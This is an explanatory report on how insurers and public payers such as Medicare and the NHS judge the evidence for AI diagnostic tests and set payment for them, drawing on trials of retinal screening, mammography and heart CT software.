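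Michael Abramoff and his colleagues published the pivotal trial in 2018. Staff at ten primary care sites photographed the eyes of 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy. The researchers compared the program's results with an expert reading centre's assessment of more detailed images. The program flagged 87.2% of people with more than mild disease and gave a negative result to 90.7% of those without it. The targets set in advance were 85% and 82.5%.

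The trial measured accuracy and did not follow patients to see whether they kept their sight. Insurers may have accepted this evidence because a proven treatment already existed. Aetna cites two large trials as the strongest support for laser surgery, which can prevent vision loss in many patients with severe retinopathy. If the treatment works and patients get it, detecting more cases should help. Medicare's contractors had no comparable trials of treatment guided by AI plaque measurements.

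Aetna does not spell out this argument. Its policy discusses studies in which people read the photographs, but no trial of autonomous software for diabetic eye disease. In one of those studies, of 290 patients, people reading digital images caught 98.2% of cases needing referral. The policy also discusses AI for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies, and calls this use unproven. In one study the software scored 0.968 in Mongolia and 0.999 in Nepal on a measure of how well a test separates sick from healthy patients, where 1 is perfect. Aetna may have good grounds for its position, since the study was retrospective and the paper describes its evidence as preliminary, but a maker reading the policy would not learn what further evidence Aetna wants.

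Besides a trial, the retinal test had the backing of the specialists who would otherwise examine many of these patients. The American Academy of Ophthalmology applied for the test's permanent billing code, 92229, with the support of the maker, then called IDx, according to DocWire News' *Medical Industry Takes an Important Step Towards Embracing AI*.

Prices under the permanent code varied until Medicare set its national rate. In *Medicare Carrier Underprices New AI Screening Code*, the American Academy of Ophthalmology objected that one Medicare contractor was paying $28.42 in Kentucky and $29.45 in Ohio while others paid $54.51. Kentucky had the country's fifth-highest rate of diabetes among adults.

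Insurers could cite professional guidelines. Anthem's guideline cites the American Diabetes Association's 2025 recommendations, which accept retinal photography read remotely or by an FDA-approved AI program as a suitable way to screen, provided that patients who need a full eye examination get a timely referral. Anthem also cites the Academy's 2024 review of 16 studies of remote screening. Like the pivotal trial, that review assessed accuracy.

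Quality measures gave clinics another reason to use the test. The Healthcare Effectiveness Data and Information Set (HEDIS) scores health plans on the care their members receive, and the Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS) adjusts what Medicare pays clinicians. Both count annual eye examinations for people with diabetes. Abramoff and colleagues report that getting the AI examination to count towards these measures was considerably quicker and simpler than securing a separate payment for each test.

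The reward can depend on a threshold. To meet the MIPS measure, a health system must have at least 80% of its diabetic patients examined. Raising the rate from 40% to 75% typically earns nothing, while the last few examinations needed to reach 80% can each be worth far more than the fee for the examination. Abramoff and colleagues write that many clinics use the software mainly to raise their scores and do not bill for the test. They mention reports that this can bring in up to ten times as much per patient, but the figure comes from a personal communication from a clinic in California.

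### What insurers have paid for

The main count of paid AI services comes from a 2023 study in which Kevin Wu and colleagues searched US insurance claims for AI billing codes. They found about 67,000 claims for software that assesses coronary artery disease and about 15,000 for retinal screening. Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, note that no other kind of AI tool had passed 10,000 claims, at a time when the FDA had cleared more than 500 devices. The count predates the permanent code for plaque analysis and the wave of private coverage in 2025, so it is a poor guide to current volumes.

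Jain and colleagues report from the same study that private insurers paid about 2.8 times as much as Medicare for code 92229. Medicare paid doctors' offices $41 in 2024, so that ratio would give a private price of about $115. Medicare sets its rates by rule, while private insurers negotiate theirs with hospitals and clinics, so the same analysis by the same program can have many prices.

Jain and colleagues also found little consistency in how the prices of AI services compared with those of their conventional alternatives. Insurers paid about as much for AI interpretation of a breast ultrasound as for an ordinary breast ultrasound. For AI analysis of plaque on a heart CT, they paid two to three times what a patient would pay out of pocket for a scan. The second comparison is rough because it sets an insurer's payment against a consumer price.

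More recent company figures mostly count people with coverage. Cleerly said insurers covered plaque analysis for over 61 million Americans when Cigna began covering it, and for over 86 million once Aetna did too. Most of those people have no chest pain and will never have the scan, so the totals are weak evidence of how often the analysis is used.

Claims data also miss some use. Abramoff and colleagues point out that the commercial claims data left out retinal tests paid for by Medicaid, which matter most in poorer areas, and tests that clinics ran for their quality scores without billing. When a clinic doesn't bill for a test, the insurer may learn that the patient had the annual eye exam but not that a program read the results.

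## Judging the evidence that an AI test helps patients

Univera Healthcare cited changes in treatment plans as evidence for AI plaque analysis, while Kaiser Permanente wanted data on long-term outcomes. People who assess medical tests for payers have a standard way of sorting such evidence, and it is older than AI diagnosis.

### Six levels of evidence

In *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991), Fryback and Thornbury proposed sorting studies of medical scans into six levels by what the researchers measured. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues adapted the levels to AI software in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025).

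| Level | What the study tests | Typical measures for AI software |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Whether the software gives usable, repeatable results | Error rate, reproducibility |
| 2. Accuracy | How often the software is right by itself | Sensitivity, specificity |
| 3. Diagnosis | Whether clinicians diagnose better with it | Radiologists' performance with and without AI |
| 4. Treatment | Whether it changes patients' care | Changes in treatment or follow-up tests |
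| 5. Patient outcome | Whether patients live longer or better | Survival, illness, quality of life |
| 6. Value to society | Whether the gain justifies the cost | Cost per extra year of life, adjusted for its quality |

Success at each level is necessary for success at the next but does not guarantee it. FDA clearance usually rests on levels 1 and 2. Medicare's contractors asked a level 4 question, whether plaque analysis changed treatment, and Kaiser Permanente asked a level 5 question.

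The level describes a study's question, not its quality. A small, uncontrolled study of deaths is at level 5 but can easily be wrong, and a large randomised trial of accuracy may be very reliable even though it is only at level 2. An assessor therefore has to look at the design as well. *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* adds a seventh level, local efficacy, because a result from one hospital may not hold at another.

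### How much evidence authorised devices have

In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed the FDA's public information on 903 AI devices authorised up to August 2024. They found a clinical study for 505 of the devices (56%) and an explicit statement that no study had been done for 218 (24%). They could not tell for the other 180. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, which generally means the maker tested the software on existing data. Another 41 were prospective but not randomised, 12 were randomised, and the rest had no stated design.

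*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* covers authorisations up to December 2025. It links only 34 devices to registered trials and 12 to published papers. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was accuracy or another stand-in for health. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of those with trials. The researchers found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they would usually have missed any that began after a device went on sale, and the true number of devices with outcome evidence is probably higher than the three in the title.

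Antonissen and colleagues searched medical journals instead and found more evidence. Of 173 AI radiology products on sale in Europe in March 2023, 66% had at least one peer-reviewed paper, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. For 31% of the products, the evidence reached level 3 or above. A product can reach level 3 without evidence on patient outcomes, for example through a study of radiologists reading scans with and without AI. The share of papers at level 3 or above rose only from 22% to 24% between the two surveys, and more than half of the newer papers were not independent of the vendor.

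In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used recalls of the same 903 devices to examine whether the missing studies mattered. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices with no clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The difference shrank when the researchers adjusted for other features, such as whether the product included hardware. For a typical device, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely.

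The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a separate study of 950 devices, in which 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause of recalls. Better testing before sale might have caught some of these errors. But recall data don't measure whether a test helps patients, because a maker has no reason to recall a device that works as described but makes no difference to them.

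### How an accurate test can fail to help

An accurate result helps a patient only if the clinician acts on it and the action is better than what would have happened anyway.

Clinicians may disregard the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to the language model GPT-4. The doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why doctors with the model scored so far below the model alone. If they were dismissing correct suggestions, a stronger model might not have helped.

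Doctors may also follow the software when it is wrong. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* reports that AI led doctors to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of cases and to abandon a right one in 1.5%, a net gain of 2.6%. A level 2 study of the software alone would not have measured how often doctors abandoned a right diagnosis.

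Sometimes the finding is correct and the clinician believes it, but the treatment stays the same or changes too little to matter. Sánchez describes a trial at four American-style comprehensive stroke centres in which automated alerts led doctors to remove blood clots about 11 minutes sooner. The trial had 243 treated patients and was not designed to be large enough to show whether they recovered better.

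Some of the extra abnormalities that an AI test finds may be harmless. In one colonoscopy trial in Sánchez's review, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. The gain was mostly in growths smaller than a centimetre, many of which might never have become dangerous, and the trial did not count cancers. First10EM's *Evidence for Diagnostic Tests*, a doctor's blog post, notes that a more sensitive test may detect a new range of disease. Older treatment trials may not apply to the additional patients. This is less of a worry for the retinal test, which looks for a disease with a proven treatment, than for plaque analysis.

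Finally, the patients in the study may differ from those the payer insures. Of the 34 trials in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared*, nine reported results for any subgroup, and only three gave figures by race or ethnicity. Many excluded pregnant women, and some excluded people who did not speak English. A study of one company's program also may not apply to a competitor's. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI plaque analysis, found that the evidence was less favourable on agreement between different companies' software than on each product's robustness.

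### AI in Swedish breast screening

The MASAI trial shows how much a large randomised study can establish. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national screening programme to either AI-supported screening or the usual reading of each mammogram by two radiologists. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read each of the others, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped radiologists look for suspicious areas.

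With AI, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. These results did not show whether single readers were missing dangerous tumours. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of the last round, after screening has missed them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's final results. The trial had a non-inferiority design, meaning that it tested whether the new method was worse by more than a set margin, in this case 20%. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval was just below the limit of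 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed.

AusDoc's headline presented this ratio as a 12% cut, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported fewer missed cancers. The rates amount to roughly 82 cancers in the group screened with AI and 93 in the group screened without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a fifth. There were also fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89), but Gommers and colleagues present that comparison as descriptive.

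The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, was statistically significant, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity in a screening trial is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. Every additional cancer found at screening raises it, including one that would never have harmed the woman. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. On those figures, most of the extra cancers would have been found later or not at all.

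The value of the extra detection depends on how many of the extra cancers are of each kind. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes the favourable view, noting that most of them were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Successful early detection finds cancers like these, but some slow-growing tumours have the same features. As Sánchez notes, none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of disease that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

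A payer with a double-reading programme has good reason to let one radiologist read most scans with this software, but much weaker reason to pay extra in the expectation of fewer deaths. Where one radiologist already reads each scan, there is no second reading to save. The closest evidence for that setting comes from AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports it alongside MASAI and a Swedish study that replaced one of two readers with AI. The review gives a pooled result for the three but advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions.

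Medicare would also hesitate because at least three quarters of the women in MASAI were under 65. But the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups, and detection has also risen with AI in ordinary practice. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women in which screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while the share of women called back stayed about the same. The women were not randomly assigned, so the study supports MASAI's findings but is weaker evidence.

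### Blood-flow analysis in English hospitals

Trial results do not always carry over to routine care. Fairbairn, Mullen and colleagues (2025) note in *Implementation of a national AI technology program on cardiovascular outcomes* that older software for reading mammograms improved accuracy in trials but brought no benefit in practice. Their study, FISH&CHIPS, followed patients in ordinary hospitals after the NHS began paying for HeartFlow's analysis of blood flow from heart CT scans.

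The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments and tests for the NHS, recommended the software in 2017. It expected savings of £9.1 million a year from avoided tests. Few hospitals took it up, partly because of the cost, so NHS England funded it centrally. At 27 hospitals, Fairbairn and colleagues compared 35,688 patients who had a heart CT before the software was introduced with 54,865 who had one afterwards. They used hospital records and death registrations to follow the patients over the next two years.

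| Within two years of the scan | Before | After | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 3.2% | 2.9% | 1.00 (0.93–1.08) |
| Heart attack | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.18 (1.05–1.34) |
| Invasive angiogram | 16.0% | 14.9% | 0.93 (0.90–0.97) |
| Angiogram that led to no stent or bypass | 8.7% | 7.3% | 0.84 (0.80–0.88) |
| Stent or bypass surgery | 7.3% | 7.6% | 1.06 (1.01–1.11) |

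A hazard ratio below 1 means the event became less likely after the software was introduced, with differences in age and existing illness taken into account. The clearest change was in angiograms that led to no treatment, which the software should prevent.

Doctors in the study sent about one scan in seven for analysis. Of the 7,863 patients whose scans were analysed, 4,390 had a result that suggested restricted blood flow. Of those, 2,406 went on to have an angiogram and 1,439 a stent or bypass. Nearly half of the patients with a positive result had no angiogram, which Fairbairn and colleagues regard as proper use of a tool that informs a doctor's judgement.

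For every 1,000 patients scanned, hospitals ordered about 143 AI analyses. About 11 fewer patients had an angiogram, and hospitals carried out about 22 fewer non-invasive heart tests. Hospitals therefore ordered roughly four analyses for each test avoided, even if the software caused the whole drop. Whether this saves money depends on the price of the analysis, and the study did not measure overall costs.

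An earlier randomised trial gives some reason for doubt. Lobig, Subramanian and colleagues (2023), in *To pay or not to pay for artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, say it showed lower costs with HeartFlow, but the figures they print are higher with the software (£1,605.50) than with routine care (£1,491.46).

The result for heart attacks is harder to interpret. The raw rates hardly differed, the adjusted risk was 18% higher after the software arrived, and a comparison of 30,665 matched pairs found no significant difference. Fairbairn and colleagues suggest that the higher risk may reflect the later group's greater exposure to the COVID-19 pandemic, or the increase in stenting, which can itself cause a heart attack. They could not test the stenting explanation because the hospital codes do not distinguish between types of heart attack. They conclude that the software was safe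 "with no difference" in heart attacks, which is a stronger claim than the adjusted result supports.

The design cannot show that the software caused any of these changes. Angiograms were already becoming less common in England before the software arrived, so part of the decline in a before-and-after comparison may have happened without it. Comparing the analysed patients with everyone else would not help either. *Prognostic Value of Coronary Computed Tomography Angiography–Derived Fractional Flow Reserve*, a follow-up paper, makes clear that doctors chose which scans to send, and they chose those of patients with signs of disease.

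There are also smaller reasons for caution. Campbell Rogers of HeartFlow, who argued for wider Medicare coverage of plaque analysis, is one of the study's authors. The study's registry entry, ISRCTN's *CT-derived fractional flow reserve in stable heart disease*, does not mark the study as registered in advance, though it lists a protocol and an analysis plan. The Medical Research Council, a public body, paid for the study.

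A payer could conclude that hospitals can adopt the software without an evident rise in deaths and that fewer patients will probably undergo an unnecessary angiogram, but not that patients live longer. It should also keep monitoring the rate of heart attacks.

NHS England paid for the software at hospitals that started using it at different times, so it could have learned more for the same money by choosing the order at random. Researchers could then have compared hospitals that had the software with similar ones still waiting for it. The stroke trial in Sánchez's review used this design, called a stepped-wedge trial.

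### Evidence of harm

A test with high specificity can still produce many false alarms. MASAI's specificity of 98.5% means about 15 false alarms per 1,000 women, more than twice the number of cancers found. The payer will cover further tests for each woman who gets a false alarm, and she will have to wait for the results.

In the worst cases, a tool both raises false alarms and misses disease. Sánchez cites an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. The hospitals had installed it before any independent evaluation. Clinicians saw one alert at a time, so they could not see the overall error rate.

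An average can also hide poor results in one group of patients. Windecker and colleagues found that 29% of clinical studies gave information by sex and 23% by age. Sánchez describes a program that selected patients for extra care and used past spending as a measure of illness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, so the program overlooked many of them. In a simulation, measuring illness directly raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program predicted spending accurately, so testing how well it did so would not have exposed the problem.

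Clinicians may rely too much on the software even when it is usually right. In one experiment in Sánchez's review, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced readers' from 79.7% to 19.8%. In another experiment, ten NHS readers looked at scans containing cancers the AI had missed. Their median sensitivity was 71% alone and 39% with the AI.

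Both experiments used far more errors than a working product would make, so they overstate the effect in practice. In MASAI, where radiologists read real scans with real software, any over-reliance did not push interval cancers above the trial's limit.

Clinicians may also lose skill by relying on AI. At four Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. The study covered only 19 doctors and three months on either side, and something else may have changed in that time. If the effect is real, a hospital that stops using an AI tool because the payer has withdrawn payment as a last resort might do worse than before it had the tool.

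### What two public payers ask for

CMS applies its most demanding test to new technology for hospital inpatients. To earn a temporary extra payment, a tool must be less than three years old, cost more than the ordinary payment covers and offer "substantial clinical improvement" over what exists. Lobig and colleagues, of Bayer and a consultancy, describe how the agency applied this test to three AI tools.

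It accepted Viz LVO, which alerts specialists to a possible stroke. The average time to notification was 7 minutes with the software and 59 without, and patients treated after its introduction left hospital less disabled than earlier patients. That was another before-and-after comparison, so differences between the patients may explain part of the result.

CMS refused payment for Rapid ASPECTS, software that scores brain damage on CT scans. Its scores matched an expert panel's more closely than radiologists' scores did, and patients in an Egyptian study were treated about 15 minutes sooner when it was used. The agency replied that agreement with experts is not clinical improvement, and that the company had not shown that the faster treatment improved patients' outcomes.

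It also refused Aidoc's software for finding blood clots in the lungs, although the company had data on shorter hospital stays and fewer deaths. It objected that the studies had not compared the software with existing methods, such as flagging urgent scans in the electronic record.

The improvement test does not apply to hospital outpatients. CMS agreed to pay separately for outpatient use of MRCP+, software that measures blockages in the bile ducts, based mainly on evidence from 3D-printed models. A company may therefore need level 5 evidence for a tool used on the wards but little more than level 1 for one used in the outpatient clinic.

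The NHS's MedTech Funding Mandate, which requires local NHS bodies to pay for selected technologies, puts more weight on cost. A tool needs a favourable assessment from NICE and must save money within three years. Its total budget impact may not exceed £20 million in any of the first three years. The mandate has covered HeartFlow's software since 2021, and Liverpool Heart and Chest Hospital's *Futuristic 3D heart scans on NHS speed up diagnosis and save millions* reports that 56 English hospitals offer it.

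These criteria would favor different products. Software that saved radiologists time without changing how patients fared could qualify for the mandate but would struggle to show CMS a clinical improvement. CMS might be satisfied by software that improved survival at a modest extra cost, but that software might fail the mandate.

An assessor can put the following questions to most AI tests:

- What does the tool replace or add to, and did the study compare it with that?
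- Which of the six levels does the evidence reach, and how sound is the study at that level?
- If the evidence stops at accuracy, does the tool find the same disease that doctors treated in earlier trials?
- Did clinicians use the tool in the study as they would in practice, and what did they do when it was wrong?
- Do the patients resemble those the payer covers, and are there separate results for the groups most likely to differ?
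- How many false alarms and missed cases are there per 1,000 patients?
- Which version did the researchers test, and what has the maker changed since?

### Whether outcome trials are too slow for software

The usual objection to asking for outcome trials is that the product will be out of date before the results arrive. MASAI partly supports this objection, since the first women joined in April 2021 and the final results came out in January 2026. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies the software as Transpara version 1.7.0, made by ScreenPoint Medical.

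But a payer need not wait for a trial's final results before covering a test. In 2023, the MASAI researchers published an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which showed that the reading workload had fallen without a drop in cancer detection. A payer could have begun covering the method then and used the interval cancer results to decide whether to continue.

The trial also tested having one radiologist read the lower-risk scans, a practice that can continue after the maker updates the software. The maker could run the old and new versions on the same stored scans and show that the new one sorts them at least as well. This would not be enough if the update changed what radiologists see on the screen or what kinds of abnormality the program reports, because the radiologists' decisions might change too.

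*1,357 AI medical devices cleared* proposes that makers test a device on existing data before clearance, study at least 500 patients prospectively around the time of clearance, and run outcome trials with at least 2,000 patients afterwards. Staging the evidence makes sense, but a fixed minimum does not suit every test. At the rate in MASAI's control group, 2,000 women would have three or four interval cancers, far too few to compare two methods. The same number of heart CT patients would have more than 300 follow-up tests, enough to detect a large change.

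Routine records can provide data on larger numbers of patients. FISH&CHIPS followed 98% of its 90,553 patients for two years using data that hospitals and registrars already collected. If hospitals were also randomly allocated, a payer could use records like these to answer many of its questions within the life of a product.

Deaths from breast cancer take much longer to count, and no study design can shorten the wait. In the meantime, a payer has to act on shorter-term measures. It can refuse to pay, pay without conditions, or pay while the follow-up continues, as the NHS can when NICE recommends a tool provisionally.

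## Setting the payment: methods, prices and incentives

Once a payer agrees to cover an AI test, it must decide how much to pay and for what. It can pay for each analysis, for a whole hospital stay, for a patient's care over a year, or for a result such as lower blood pressure. The choice affects how often clinicians use a tool and whether anyone loses money if the tool doesn't help.

Medicare mostly bases its prices on costs. Palmer (2026), writing for STAT News, observed that CMS is good at estimating the cost of physical items, from a cotton swab to the wear on a CT scanner, but less good at estimating the cost of an algorithm that predicts heart risk from the scan. Most of the algorithm's cost comes from developing it, and running it on one more scan costs very little.

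| Method | What the amount reflects | What one more use brings the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged payment | Average cost of a visit or stay | Nothing extra |
| Fee per use | Estimated cost of the service | The whole fee |
| Inpatient add-on | Up to 65% of the technology's estimated cost | Up to the maximum, if the stay costs more than the ordinary payment |
| Capitation, a fixed sum per patient per period | Expected cost of a patient's care | Nothing extra |
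| Outcome payment | A set fee, partly withheld | The withheld part, if patients reach the target |

### Packaged payment and capitation

Under a packaged payment, the hospital bears the full cost of the software and keeps any savings made during the visit or stay. Suppose Medicare pays a hospital $10,000 for a stay, whether or not it uses software that costs $100 per patient. The hospital gains if the software shortens stays enough to save more than $100 per patient. It loses money if the benefit is a stroke prevented two years later, or if the savings go to someone else. American radiologists usually bill separately for reading a scan, so a program that halves their reading time may save the hospital nothing.

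Packaging therefore discourages waste, but it also discourages hospitals from buying some tools that would help patients. With packaging, the payer often cannot tell from the claim whether the hospital used the software.

Capitation extends the same logic to all of a patient's care, so the organisation that pays for the software can also gain from a stroke avoided later. Yet *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), which came out of a workshop held by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), cites a survey of 276 organisations with contracts that reward them for controlling the total cost of care, in which only a third had adopted digital technology for a common, high-priority chronic condition. The workshop's participants, who included technology developers and investors, gave several reasons for the slow adoption. A clinic usually has contracts with many insurers and can't redesign its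 work for the few that pay this way. It also has to buy the software and retrain staff before it sees any savings, and may be unable to show which tool produced them.

### A fee for each use

Medicare pays hospital outpatient clinics $950.50 for each AI plaque analysis in 2026. The American College of Cardiology's *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025) records that CMS put the service's permanent code, 75577, in payment group 1511. This is one of Medicare's new technology groups, which are for services without enough past claims to place them in an ordinary group. Each group covers a range of estimated costs, $901 to $1,000 for group 1511, and Medicare pays the midpoint. The price is therefore an estimate of what an analysis costs a hospital, and it does not depend on how many heart attacks the analysis prevents.

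At this rate, 100,000 analyses cost about $95 million, and patients or their supplementary insurers normally owe a fifth of that. The hospital's incentive depends on how it buys the software. The table compares a flat licence of $300,000 a year with a charge of $800 per analysis. Both prices are hypothetical, and the figures exclude staff time.

| Analyses per year | Medicare fees | Surplus with the flat licence | Surplus with the charge per analysis |
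|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $190,100 | –$109,900 | $30,100 |
| 500 | $475,250 | $175,250 | $75,250 |
| 1,000 | $950,500 | $650,500 | $150,500 |
| 2,000 | $1,901,000 | $1,601,000 | $301,000 |

With the licence, the hospital breaks even at 316 analyses. Each further analysis brings in $950.50 at almost no cost, so the hospital has a strong reason to analyse every eligible scan. The charge per analysis cuts the hospital's gain to $150.50 per analysis, but the software company earns $800 each time, so it also has a reason to encourage use.

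Several things limit this incentive. A patient needs a heart CT before the software can analyse anything, and in most of the country Medicare's written terms limit payment to certain kinds of chest pain and grades of arterial narrowing. The doctor who orders the analysis may not share in the hospital's fee. But a patient can meet all the coverage terms and still get no benefit, for example if the doctor would have prescribed the same drugs anyway. If this were true of one analysis in five, $19 million of the $95 million would be spent on analyses that didn't help patients. The real share is unknown, and Medicare can't work it out from claims, which don't record what the doctor would have done without the software.

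A fee per use also helps by leading clinics to adopt tools they would otherwise have to fund themselves, but it encourages useless analyses as much as useful ones.

PHTI describes a related problem with AI that assists a doctor. If the software shortens a visit but the fee stays the same, the doctor can see and bill for more patients, and total spending rises. Medicare could reduce the fee to match the shorter visit. Workshop participants expected clinics to respond to a lower fee by avoiding the AI, moving to better-paid services, or using the software only for patients on whom they could still make money.

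### Software as a Medical Service

Device makers have long asked Medicare for a standard way to pay for algorithms. AdvaMed (2026), their American trade association, complained in February that CMS had spent eight years requesting comments on digital medicine while doing little to clarify payment. AuntMinnie's *AdvaMed urges faster reimbursement pathway for AI-enabled medtech* describes an earlier letter from senators calling for uniform payment standards for "algorithm-based health care services". The senators defined these services as FDA-cleared software that aids diagnosis or treatment and produces information a clinician could not otherwise get, without requiring evidence that patients do better.

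Software fits badly into Medicare's ordinary outpatient groups, which combine services that are clinically similar and use similar resources. CMS bases the rates on hospitals' costs, which it estimates from the charges on claims from two years earlier. The conversion from charges to costs can be very rough. For inpatient rates in fiscal year 2027, CMS counts each dollar of CT charges as 3.2 cents of cost. At that ratio, a hospital that listed an AI analysis as a $2,000 CT charge would appear to have spent $64 on it.

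In July 2026, CMS proposed an interim policy for hospital outpatient payments in 2027. Auble (2026), in a post for the law firm Reed Smith, sets out the main parts:

- CMS would replace the term "software as a service" with "Software as a Medical Service" (SaMS), to avoid confusion with ordinary cloud computing.
- It would designate 36 billing codes as SaMS and move 21 of them from ordinary groups to new technology groups, at about their 2026 rates. SaMS codes already in new technology groups would stay where they were.
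- It would move 10 codes for algorithmic analysis of laboratory tests out of the laboratory fee schedule and into the same groups, on the grounds that the analysis itself is not a laboratory service.
- It would give SaMS claims a tracking label, "O1", which would also let hospitals collect a separate payment for each service.

The proposal would not change how Medicare treats software that it already packages or doesn't pay for. A hospital could therefore receive a full fee for one company's program and nothing extra for another's, depending on how CMS classified their codes before 2026.

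CMS also asked whether to discount the price when a hospital bills for several SaMS analyses at once. Two programs can analyse the same heart scan, one for plaque and the other for blood flow. If each had a rate of $950.50, the hospital would get $1,901 under O1 as proposed. Under Medicare's usual discount for multiple procedures, it would get the full rate for one and half for the other, or $1,425.75. The discount would weaken the incentive to run every available program on a scan, but it would also reduce payment when both results were useful.

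The O1 label would let CMS count SaMS claims and measure their growth, which is difficult when the codes are scattered across ordinary groups. It would not show whether an analysis was right or changed the patient's treatment. Palmer reported that CMS had signalled that it intended to build a payment structure that takes patient outcomes into account. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) called the interim arrangement "a structured holding pen" and noted that it was not yet a full value-based method.

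CMS finalised the outpatient rule on 3 November 2026, according to *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* (Muoio, 2026). A month later, *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported that the rule recognised SaMS for reimbursement. Officials were still working out the biggest question in the July proposal, how to value certain AI services, and were asking companies for suggestions.

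### The inpatient add-on

Medicare's packaged payment for a hospital stay depends on the patient's diagnosis and severity of illness. For some new technologies, Medicare adds a temporary payment, the new technology add-on. The amount is 65% of the smaller of two figures:

- the cost of the technology
- the amount by which the cost of the stay exceeds the ordinary payment

If the stay costs no more than the ordinary payment, the add-on is zero.

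Viz.ai's stroke alert software was the first AI program to earn an add-on, for fiscal year 2021. CMS put its cost at $1,600 per case, which made the maximum add-on $1,040. Suppose the ordinary payment for a stroke patient is $20,000. If the stay costs $21,000, the excess is $1,000 and the hospital gets an add-on of $650. The add-on reaches $1,040 once the stay costs $21,600. If faster treatment helps the patient go home early and the stay costs $19,500, the hospital gets no add-on, though it keeps the $500 it saved. The add-on therefore goes to hospitals whose patients were expensive to treat, whether or not the software worked well for those patients.

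The formula also needs a cost per case, which is hard to define for software sold by subscription. If a hospital pays $50,000 a year and uses the program on 100 patients, the cost is $500 per patient and the maximum add-on is $325. If CMS sets the add-on at that level and use grows to 500 patients, the hospital could collect up to $162,500 for a $50,000 subscription. CMS received several applications for subscription products for fiscal year 2027 and asked the public whether to update cost-per-case estimates each year with new subscriber data. Yearly updates would reduce the overpayment but make hospitals' add-on income harder to predict.

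Viz.ai's software qualified by passing the substantial clinical improvement test. Devices with the FDA's breakthrough designation could already take an alternative route, which CMS had opened for applications from fiscal year 2021. On this route, CMS accepted the designation in place of proof that a technology was new and a substantial improvement, so the maker had to show only that the technology was costly enough (California Hospital Association, 2026). The designation is weak evidence of improvement because the FDA can grant it before authorising a device, based on what the device is expected to do.

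Most applicants chose the alternative route. *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System Final Rule* (2026), a summary of the rule that CMS released on 31 July, lists 32 applications by that route and 15 by the traditional one. After withdrawals and rejections for ineligibility, 22 alternative and 8 traditional applications remained.

The 22 included Aidoc's CARE Multi-Triage CT Body, which flags suspected urgent findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. CMS approved an add-on of up to $137.53 per case, which implies an average cost of about $212. According to Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026), Aidoc announced the add-on on 13 August, and hospitals can claim the payment for three years from 1 October 2026. The software received its breakthrough designation in September 2025.

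CMS had earlier refused an add-on for Aidoc's lung clot software, which it assessed under the full improvement test. The newer program covers many more conditions and did not have to pass that test, so its add-on is not evidence that CMS has found that it benefits patients.

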